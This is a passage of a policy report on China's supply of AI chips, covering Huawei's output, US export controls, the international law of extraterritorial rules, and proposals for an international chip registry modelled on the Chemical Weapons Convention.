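| All 572,000 Huawei chips are 950PRs | 4.6 billion |
| All 572,000 Huawei chips are 910Cs | 6.9 billion |
| All 678,000 Nvidia chips are H20s | 1.6 billion |
| All 678,000 Nvidia chips are H200s | 10.7 billion |

Huawei could have supplied anywhere from less than half to over four times as much computing power as Nvidia. The IDC data are reasonable evidence that Chinese companies are buying many more domestic chips, but they don't show who supplies most of the country's new computing power.

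### Design, fabrication and memory

China is closest to independence in chip design. Nine of the 11 Chinese companies in IDC's report shipped more chips than a year earlier. Hart reports that Biren, one of the smaller designers, increased its revenue nearly twentyfold to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, still less than 8 percent of what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales in one quarter. Huawei plans a new Ascend generation every year until 2029. It now expects to release the Ascend 960 in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and expects it to have twice the performance of its predecessor, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Chinese designers still rely heavily on American design software, which the US government withheld for six weeks in 2025.

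Fabrication is less separate. SMIC makes the 950PR on a 7-nanometer-class process. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of increasing output at 7 and 5 nanometers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, but Tom's Hardware expected demand to exceed that.

Foreign factories make some of the chips that Chinese companies design. CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei, enough for about a million 910Cs. Part of Huawei's recent output may therefore depend on Taiwanese silicon that it cannot easily replace. Other Chinese designers were still ordering from TSMC and Samsung in autumn 2026. Both foundries stopped some shipments to Chinese customers after the November rule and are waiting for licenses, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved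 exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule pushes these designers from foreign factories to SMIC, where they must compete with Huawei for capacity.

High-bandwidth memory may be an even tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled Samsung memory before the American controls of December 2024, and the memory maker CXMT has been trying to produce its own. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT might make about two million stacks in 2026. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so two million would be enough for about 250,000 chips.

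Huawei shipped more than twice that many accelerators in six months, if IDC is right. Huawei may be using up its Korean stockpile, or Chinese memory production may have grown faster than SemiAnalysis expected. The company has also developed its own memory for the 950 series. The version it announced for the 950PR moves about 1,600 gigabytes a second, one-third of the H200's speed. Huawei seems to have accepted slower memory to control its supply.

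A rough calculation suggests why memory could run out before silicon. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size. If 40 percent work, the wafer yields 32 good dies, enough for 16 processors. Making 572,000 processors would take about 36,000 wafers over six months, or 6,000 a month, well below the 20,000 that SMIC's target implies. But phone processors and other companies' AI chips use the same production lines, and a lower yield would considerably increase the number of wafers needed.

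### Tools and software

China relies even more on foreign chipmaking equipment than on foreign chip factories. Industry estimates suggest that domestic suppliers received roughly a third of Chinese spending on this equipment in 2025. Chinese firms are competitive in cleaning and etching machines but supply almost no advanced lithography, so allied controls on ASML and Tokyo Electron matter a great deal. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was telling chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. It also reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

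The main software obstacle is CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, which most AI developers already know. Huawei's alternative is CANN. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model of April 2026 for Ascend chips and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba and Tencent offered the model through their cloud services within hours, and that the price of the 950PR rose about 20 percent as demand grew.

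This is good evidence that Chinese software can run a leading model for many users, but weaker evidence that it can train one, which requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for weeks. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. The patterns cannot show where those chips were. Smugglers may have brought some into China, but before November 2026 a Chinese company could also have rented them abroad. V4's weights are available in standard formats that work with CUDA-based software, so developers outside China can use the model without buying Huawei's hardware.

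### Huawei's customers outside China

AI hardware would split into two international blocs only if other countries bought Chinese hardware, and the quantities reported so far are very small. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered older Ascend 910B chips, in quantities in the low thousands, to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a sale. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Ascend processors by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. Huawei has also said it planned to start selling its AI hardware in South Korea in 2026.

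Even if Huawei had delivered all 3,000 chips to Malaysia, they would have equaled about half a percent of its reported shipments for the first half of 2026. American pressure is part of the reason Huawei exports so little, since BIS warned in 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere might break US law. But Chinese customers also want more chips than Huawei can make, and Beijing wants them to have those chips. Huawei will probably not export many chips until it has capacity to spare, so weak foreign sales today are not strong evidence that foreign buyers would refuse its products.

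### Computing power from abroad

China's AI companies also rely on foreign chips that never enter the country. The Institute for Progress forecast implied that rented and smuggled chips would supply almost two-fifths of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The other 60 percent or so would include licensed imports and lawfully bought older hardware as well as domestic chips, so China's own factories would supply less than that, even with Huawei's rapid growth.

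The November rule has made the forecast out of date, but it is not yet clear by how much. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia B300s, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. Under the new limit, a Chinese company can rent up to 222 B300s without its supplier needing a license, and even buying that many would cost far less than $150 million. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express.

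Companies that lose access to rented chips can use more domestic ones, buy H200s if both governments let them, move to American data centers, or train smaller models. Huawei probably cannot replace the lost chips in the short run, because its output already falls short of demand. The rule is therefore likely to reduce China's total computing power first and increase its purchases of domestic chips later, when factories can supply them.

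### Washington's controls and Beijing's plans

China's effort to replace foreign chips began long before the American controls. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the semiconductor industry in 2014 and included the industry in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. A third round of the fund raised about $47 billion in 2024.

Years of subsidy had not stopped Chinese AI companies from buying Nvidia chips. Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Domestic chips were slower and harder to program, and private companies had little reason to buy them while they could get better ones. The controls gave them one by cutting off Nvidia's best chips and making every later purchase uncertain. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again three months later. A company planning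 a data center for the next five years could reasonably prefer a weaker chip that it expected to keep getting.

Since late 2025 Beijing has intervened more directly. When Washington approved H200 sales, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed and considered requiring importers to buy domestic chips as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Companies now need Beijing's approval to import the Nvidia chips that the United States allows. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips.

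Washington keeps Blackwell chips out of China, while Beijing has been the main obstacle to H200 sales, at least until Nvidia stopped shipping the chip. If the United States lifted its remaining controls, Chinese companies would probably buy many Blackwells. But Beijing would have strong reasons to limit the number, because it has seen that Washington can cut off supplies and would not want Huawei to lose its customers.

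The causes of Huawei's growth are hard to separate because the subsidies, the controls and a worldwide AI boom all overlapped. The history of the American satellite industry shows the risk of attributing an entire change in market share to one rule. The timing suggests that Chinese policy funded much of the supply while American controls created much of the demand, and that Beijing's limits on purchases of American chips now protect that demand when Washington relaxes its controls.

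### Whether selling more would slow Huawei down

Supporters of H200 sales want Chinese developers to keep using American technology. Kessler said in January 2026 that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang argues that many of the world's best AI researchers work in China and that the United States should want them to use American products. Some officials, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, thought the H200 was strong enough to compete with Huawei without letting China overtake the United States. On this view, each sale denies Huawei revenue it could spend on its next chip and gives programmers another reason to keep writing for CUDA.

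Opponents say the chips help China where it is weakest. Aaron Bartnick, a former White House technology official, called the decision "so shortsighted" and thought the United States had received little of consequence in return. The 879,868 approved chips would have a combined TPP of at least 13.9 billion, about twice that of 572,000 Ascend 910Cs. If all of them arrived, they could give China as much computing power as Huawei would supply in a year at its early 2026 pace, even on a high estimate of Huawei's shipments.

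The disagreement is partly about what limits Huawei, which is short of factory capacity and perhaps memory rather than customers. A Chinese company that buys an H200 today is therefore likely to use it alongside any Ascend chips it can get, and Huawei will sell any Ascends the company doesn't buy to someone else. If Huawei were short of customers, each H200 would probably replace one or two of its chips and reduce the money it has for research, but Beijing can cut imports whenever they threaten domestic sales. Under current conditions, H200 exports would add a good deal to China's computing power and do little to delay Huawei.

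The argument about software is stronger, because engineers who work on H200s keep using CUDA. This could matter more in two or three years, if Chinese factories catch up with demand and customers can choose between the two systems. But Beijing would have to let them choose, and its handling of the H20 and H200 suggests it would do so only while Chinese factories could not meet their needs.

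## International law and proposals for a shared chip registry

American reporting duties on foreign companies could become a precedent in three senses.

- *Legal precedent.* Customary international law, the unwritten part of international law, develops from what states do and accept as lawful. If Washington questions Malaysian data centers about their customers for years and other governments treat this as lawful, a later government can cite the practice.
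- *Imitation.* Another state may write a similar rule because it finds the rule useful, whatever lawyers think of it.
- *A lasting institution.* An office, a form or a control list may outlive its first purpose and serve a new one.

The direct product rule is an example of a lasting institution. The United States introduced it in 1959 for military goods, and it caused little controversy for sixty years, according to Teter's *Out of Control* (2026), a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law. The rule was still available in 2020 for use against Huawei. Similarly, when the Cold War committee CoCom closed in 1994, its members kept its lists of controlled goods while they negotiated the Wassenaar Arrangement.

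Other states have begun to imitate the American rules. China's suspended rare earth rules claim jurisdiction over foreign-made goods, as the American rules do. Malaysia's planned disclosure duty includes only the monitoring and would apply only inside Malaysia, where the government clearly has the right to regulate. It is more uncertain whether the American practice has become a legal precedent, because that depends on whether other governments accept it as lawful.

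### Grounds for regulating a company abroad

Under customary international law, a state may make rules for conduct abroad only if it has a "genuine connection" with what it regulates. Lawyers usually look for one of a few traditional grounds. Suppose a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor buys H100s from a Taiwanese manufacturer, and American law requires the data center to disclose its customers.

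A state may regulate conduct on its own territory, but the data center, its records and its staff are all in Malaysia. Territorial jurisdiction does allow the United States to set conditions on chips that leave the country, which is why Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, considers ordinary American export limits lawful. Territorial jurisdiction does not cover a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Johor.

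A state may also regulate its own nationals wherever they are. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company's place of incorporation and registered office as the usual tests of its nationality. By those tests the Johor company is Malaysian, even though it owns American chips. An American company's Malaysian subsidiary is a harder case. The United States often claims authority over such subsidiaries because Americans control them, but Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, notes that states have not generally accepted this theory. The US government could avoid the problem by ordering the parent in California to report what its subsidiary knows.

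The effects doctrine lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects on its territory. Competition authorities use it against foreign cartels that raise domestic prices. A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor might build something that harms Americans, but several uncertain steps lie between the rental and the harm. Teter finds such chains of events too speculative to justify the direct product rules. The connection to harm is even weaker for a duty to disclose customers, most of whom may have nothing to do with China.

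The protective principle, which concerns threats to a state's security, is the best legal basis for the American rules. The standard examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency. The European Communities described a narrow version when they protested against the pipeline controls in 1982, limiting it to acts that states with developed legal systems generally treat as crimes. Renting out computing power is legal almost everywhere, so the narrow version would not support American controls on it.

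Voetelink, who teaches at the Netherlands Defence Academy, uses a broader version. He argues that the principle can justify most direct product rules, because the United States fears that an adversary will use the products against it. He is less sure about the 2022 controls on China. He calls this "uncharted waters" because Chinese work on AI is very different from espionage or counterfeiting, but he also takes seriously China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. He wants the United States to explain how each rule protects its security.

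Even on this broader view, some questions to a data center are easier to defend than others. Whether a customer has a Chinese parent company bears directly on the threat Washington claims. A demand for the full customer list of a data center with no Chinese customers would be hard to justify as self-protection. The November rule is closer to the first example, because its questions concern the data center's checks on ownership and control.

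### Where the scholars disagree

Dodge, a law professor who wrote before the November rule, is more doubtful than Voetelink. He thinks none of the traditional grounds for jurisdiction covers the direct product rules. Those grounds are only examples of a genuine connection, so a new ground is possible, but he finds it unclear whether a technology's American origin is enough.

Teter thinks a rule limited to goods that the government has identified as dangerous, such as advanced chips, is probably lawful. She thinks the rules tied to footnotes on the Entity List probably are not, because they can cover almost any product made with American technology, including household electronics.

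Her main example is Seagate, a disk drive company incorporated in Ireland. It made drives in Asia with machines that were direct products of controlled technology, and sold the drives to Huawei. The drives were ordinary goods that it could have sold to most customers without a license. Seagate settled with BIS in 2023 for about $300 million.

Teter also argues that Washington has damaged its own security defense by bargaining. It suspended its rule on majority-owned subsidiaries in return for Chinese restraint on rare earths, which she takes as a sign that the rule was an economic tool. This is only moderately convincing, since governments also trade away weapons they consider vital, and a shortage of rare earths is itself a security problem. Washington's 15 percent share of Nvidia's H20 revenue and its tax on H200s bound for China are better evidence for her argument, because it is hard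 to explain how a payment to the US Treasury makes a dangerous chip safer.

*Extraterritoriality's Empire*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, notes that few international lawyers dispute states' broad authority to legislate abroad, but argues that self-determination, the right of a people to govern itself, should limit that authority. On this view, Malaysians could object to an American disclosure rule even if there were a good security reason for it, because they had no part in making the rule.

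The views of other governments may matter more than those of scholars, since customary law depends on what states accept. Dodge points out that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not protest against the 2022 chip controls as Europeans had protested in 1982. Voetelink warns that others can easily mistake such silence for acceptance. The Dutch government is no longer silent, and now calls the extraterritorial parts of the MATCH Act unacceptable. Malaysia has promised to comply with American rules, but a government may comply to keep its supply of chips without agreeing that the rules are lawful.

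China's position is awkward because its rare earth rules would make the same kind of claim it protests against. If China and the United States both keep making such claims, the origin of a technology will gradually become a more accepted basis for jurisdiction, and smaller states will find it harder to object.

No court is likely to settle the question soon. The United States withdrew its general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. A company could sue in an American court, where judges prefer to read an unclear statute so that it does not violate international law. Teter uses this principle to argue that Congress did not authorize the broadest direct product rules, but she expects such a case to fail because American judges defer heavily to the government on national security.

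### A legal duty or a condition of purchase

A seller may ask a buyer for information that a foreign government has no right to request. Discussing American sanctions, Dodge cites other scholars' view that international law gives foreigners no right of access to American markets or banks. By the same reasoning, an American manufacturer may refuse to sell H100s to a data center that hides its customers' identities, and the US government may order the manufacturer to refuse, even though the data center has broken no law.

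The two kinds of control differ in what happens to a company that refuses to comply. Under the November rule, a data center that will not answer its supplier's questions mainly risks losing supplies, so the customer checks work as a condition of purchase. But an operator that rents more than 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a license is itself breaking American law. WilmerHale sees this license requirement as regulating a service that companies outside the United States provide.

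The customer checks are less like an ordinary condition of sale when the seller is Taiwanese or the buyer already owns the chips. In the first case, the United States is withholding another country's goods, which it can do only if the direct product rule is lawful. In the second, the buyer bought the chips under different terms, perhaps years ago, and cannot return them for a refund if it objects to the new terms.

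European governments objected in 1982 even where their companies had promised by contract to obey American export rules. They argued that a private contract could not give the United States authority that international law denied it, and that a company could not give up its government's right to protest. The argument is sound, but it would not help a Malaysian data center much, because the supplier could still decline to ship even if Malaysia protested.

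The customer checks also have limited value as a legal precedent, because a government that lets its companies answer a supplier's questions has not accepted that the US government may order them to.

### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

On 12 December 2022, China challenged the October 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) by requesting consultations with the United States. The complaint invokes agreements on trade in goods, services, investment and intellectual property. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports China's argument that Washington had defined national security too broadly. Taiwan asked to join the talks because its companies earned 26 percent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021, according to a reply from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The United States refused a similar request from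 Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine (Taipei Times, 2023). Nearly four years after the complaint, there has been no ruling.

The main American defense is the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It allows a member to take any action "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations and trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. The United States holds that each member decides for itself whether the exception applies. Its spokesman said in 2022 that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for security issues, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022).

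A WTO panel rejected the broadest form of that defense in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit. It held that members generally define their own security interests but must do so in good faith, and may not relabel trade interests as security interests. In December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint, another panel ruled that the exception did not cover American steel tariffs.

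The chip controls have a better security case than the steel tariffs did. American officials can point to military uses of AI and to Chinese policies that link civilian and military research. They would have more trouble giving a security reason for the conditions that bring in revenue or investment.

Even if China won its WTO complaint, the ruling would probably change nothing, because the United States could suspend it by appealing. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. The complaint does put China's objection on record, so the United States cannot claim that every important trading state has accepted its controls.

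### The European Union's blocking statute

The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists. A company must tell the European Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects its interests, and it can sue to recover losses the law causes. It can also ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests.

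The statute applies only to the laws on its list. After its update in 2018, the list covered American measures on Cuba and Iran but not the Export Administration Regulations. The Commission could propose adding the regulations. If they were added, a German data center might need the Commission's permission to answer a supplier's questions about Chinese customers.

Enforcement has been difficult even for listed laws, because companies fear American penalties more than European ones. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a German telephone company that had cancelled its contracts with an Iranian bank. The court held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but must show that it had another reason if the evidence suggests it was obeying a listed law. The court also required judges to weigh the consequences of enforcement against the risk of American penalties.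 A company that chooses its explanation carefully can therefore often comply with American law.

For chips, the statute has a more basic weakness, because it cannot make anyone sell to a German company that it stops from answering Washington's questions. European privacy law could cause more friction, because it restricts transfers of personal data ordered by a foreign authority unless an international agreement provides for them. Some owners of a data center's customers are individuals, so part of the information Washington wants is personal data. An agreement would remove that obstacle and most of the argument about jurisdiction, since a state that has consented to a reporting system can hardly call it an intrusion.

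### Proposals for reporting by agreement

BIS collects reports to keep chips away from China. Several groups of AI researchers have proposed reporting systems that would instead let all participating states, including the United States and China, check that none of them is secretly training dangerous AI systems.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an earlier language model, set out much of the basic design:

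1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory.
2. The company keeps records that can prove to an inspector which training run produced the snapshot.
3. Governments monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

A simple calculation explains why the last step is necessary. Suppose that a country has registered 100,000 chips and a company uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 300 registered chips at random, the probability that they miss all of the company's chips is

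0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one snapshot that the company's records do not account for. But if the company bought its 1,000 chips secretly, those chips are not in the registry, and inspectors will not find them no matter how many registered chips they examine.

Later proposals describe the missing list in more detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have owners register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and would require an update for each sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start with the factories, where far fewer companies need monitoring. Inspectors would compare chipmakers' reports with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies.

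*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates declarations of who owns computing power from declarations of how they use it. It notes that ownership is less sensitive, which suggests that governments could start with ownership declarations. States would check the declarations through several independent methods, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and programs that protect whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still detect a violation.

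The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that wants to halt work on AI more capable than humans. The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The November rule lets a Chinese company rent about 47 times that much. Inspectors would monitor these sites continuously and could rerun a task to check that it was what the site had declared. A site would have to switch off its chips if inspectors could not be confident about how it was using them. The draft compares this requirement to the rule that American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector present. The draft presents its thresholds as best guesses.

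| Proposal | What is declared | Who declares | Threshold | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Training runs, with tracking of chip supply | Companies that train models | Large quantities of specialized AI chips; consumer devices exempt | Inspectors acting for governments |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Ownership and location of chips | Chip owners and data center operators | AI chips, with no minimum number | A central regulator keeps the registry |
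| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Output, specifications and sales | Chipmakers, factories and suppliers | High-performance chips, still to be defined | An international body or national regulators, with surprise audits |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Ownership and use of large clusters | AI companies and cloud providers | Thousands of chips | Participating states |
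| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Clusters and how they are used | Participating states | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | The treaty's technical body, on site |

The thresholds differ because the proposals have different purposes. A registry meant to reveal the largest training projects can exclude a university with 50 chips. The draft treaty would ban training well below the level of current leading models, so it has to cover small clusters as well. A low threshold makes it harder to hide a project by dividing it among sites, but it also covers many laboratories that pose no danger and would require a much larger inspection staff.

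### Comparing declarations, as for chemicals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. The convention bans chemical weapons but allows trade in many chemicals with both civilian and military uses. Its reporting system is the closest working model for a chip registry.

Each member government collects reports from its companies and sends national totals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. For most chemicals in the convention's second category of risk, reporting starts at one tonne a year, and for those in the third at 30 tonnes. The totals show the country's imports from and exports to every other country. The organization compares the importing and exporting countries' figures and asks about differences larger than the reporting threshold.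 Its inspectors also visit declared plants.

A chip registry could work the same way. For example, if one country declared exporting 10,000 H100s to another in 2028 but the importer declared only 9,200, the missing 800 chips would have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million. That is slightly more than the November limit, so the registry's staff would open an inquiry.

1. They ask both governments for shipping records. The 800 chips turn out to be in 100 servers.
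2. Forty servers, with 320 chips, left on 29 December and arrived in January. The importing country will count them in its next declaration.
3. Twenty-five servers, with 200 chips, passed through a free-trade zone and went on to a third country, which has declared them.
4. Nobody can account for the other 35 servers, with 280 chips. The staff give their serial numbers to both governments, and inspectors visit the buyer.

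Most of the gap had an innocent explanation, as discrepancies in declared chemical trade often do. Governments often declared different amounts of chemicals because they counted transit shipments differently. In 2008, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed on guidelines that define an import or export by physical movement across a border. A chip registry would need a similar rule from the start, because companies bill many chips to Singapore that never go there.

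Matching totals would not prove that no chips had been smuggled. If the importing country had received all 10,000 chips and a smuggler had moved 800 of them abroad the following month, the two declarations would still have agreed. A registry would also need regular counts of the chips in each country because chips, unlike the chemicals that factories use up, work for years and change owners.

Chips are easier to track than chemicals in other respects. A few foundries make nearly all advanced AI chips, while thousands of plants make or use the declared chemicals. Each chip can also carry its own number, whereas one tonne of a chemical looks like any other. Checking how chips are used is difficult, however. An inspector can test a sample from a chemical plant for a banned substance, but a server looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or recommending products.

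### Whether American reports would help a registry

A registry needs a definition of an AI chip, a unit of measurement, and companies used to keeping records. American export controls have produced all three. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites a 2025 BIS rule in discussing how to define a high-performance chip. The monthly reports under the November rule already contain most of what an exporting country would have to declare. BIS also has experience collecting American companies' declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

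A registry built from American records would have large gaps, and it would be least informative about China, the country the US government most wants to monitor. The monthly reports cover sales to American-owned recipients in only five countries. They also omit the processors that Huawei has made in China, where Chinese suppliers account for about half the market or more.

Washington's use of the information could do more damage. A company that declares lawful trade under the chemical convention can normally continue it, but a data center that reveals a large Chinese customer under the November rule may lose its chips. Operators therefore have a reason to ask fewer questions or arrange their business to avoid learning the answers. Beijing has already penalized foreign firms that trace Chinese supply chains, and it would probably see a registry based on American forms as a way to find China's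 remaining suppliers.

The history of chemical controls gives some reason for optimism that one-sided export controls can coexist with a shared reporting system. In 1985 a group of mostly Western countries, the Australia Group, began to coordinate export controls on chemicals that Iraq was using to make weapons. Iran and several developing countries later attacked the group as discriminatory, but they still joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, as did China. However, the convention's members all gave up the same weapons and accepted the same inspections. The United States has not offered to limit its own AI chips or to open its data centers to Chinese inspectors, and without a similar exchange China would have little reason to report to a shared registry.

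*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that shared export controls may not survive if one country later decides to break the agreement. A registry would at least give the other members a record of how many chips that country had when it withdrew.

The United States and the countries that host its customers' data centers could start much sooner. Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of chip buyers and plans to make its data centers declare their imports. If BIS shared its delivery figures and Malaysia its import figures, the two governments could compare them without a treaty. Unlike the November rule, this exchange would give Malaysian officials something in return for the information they collect.
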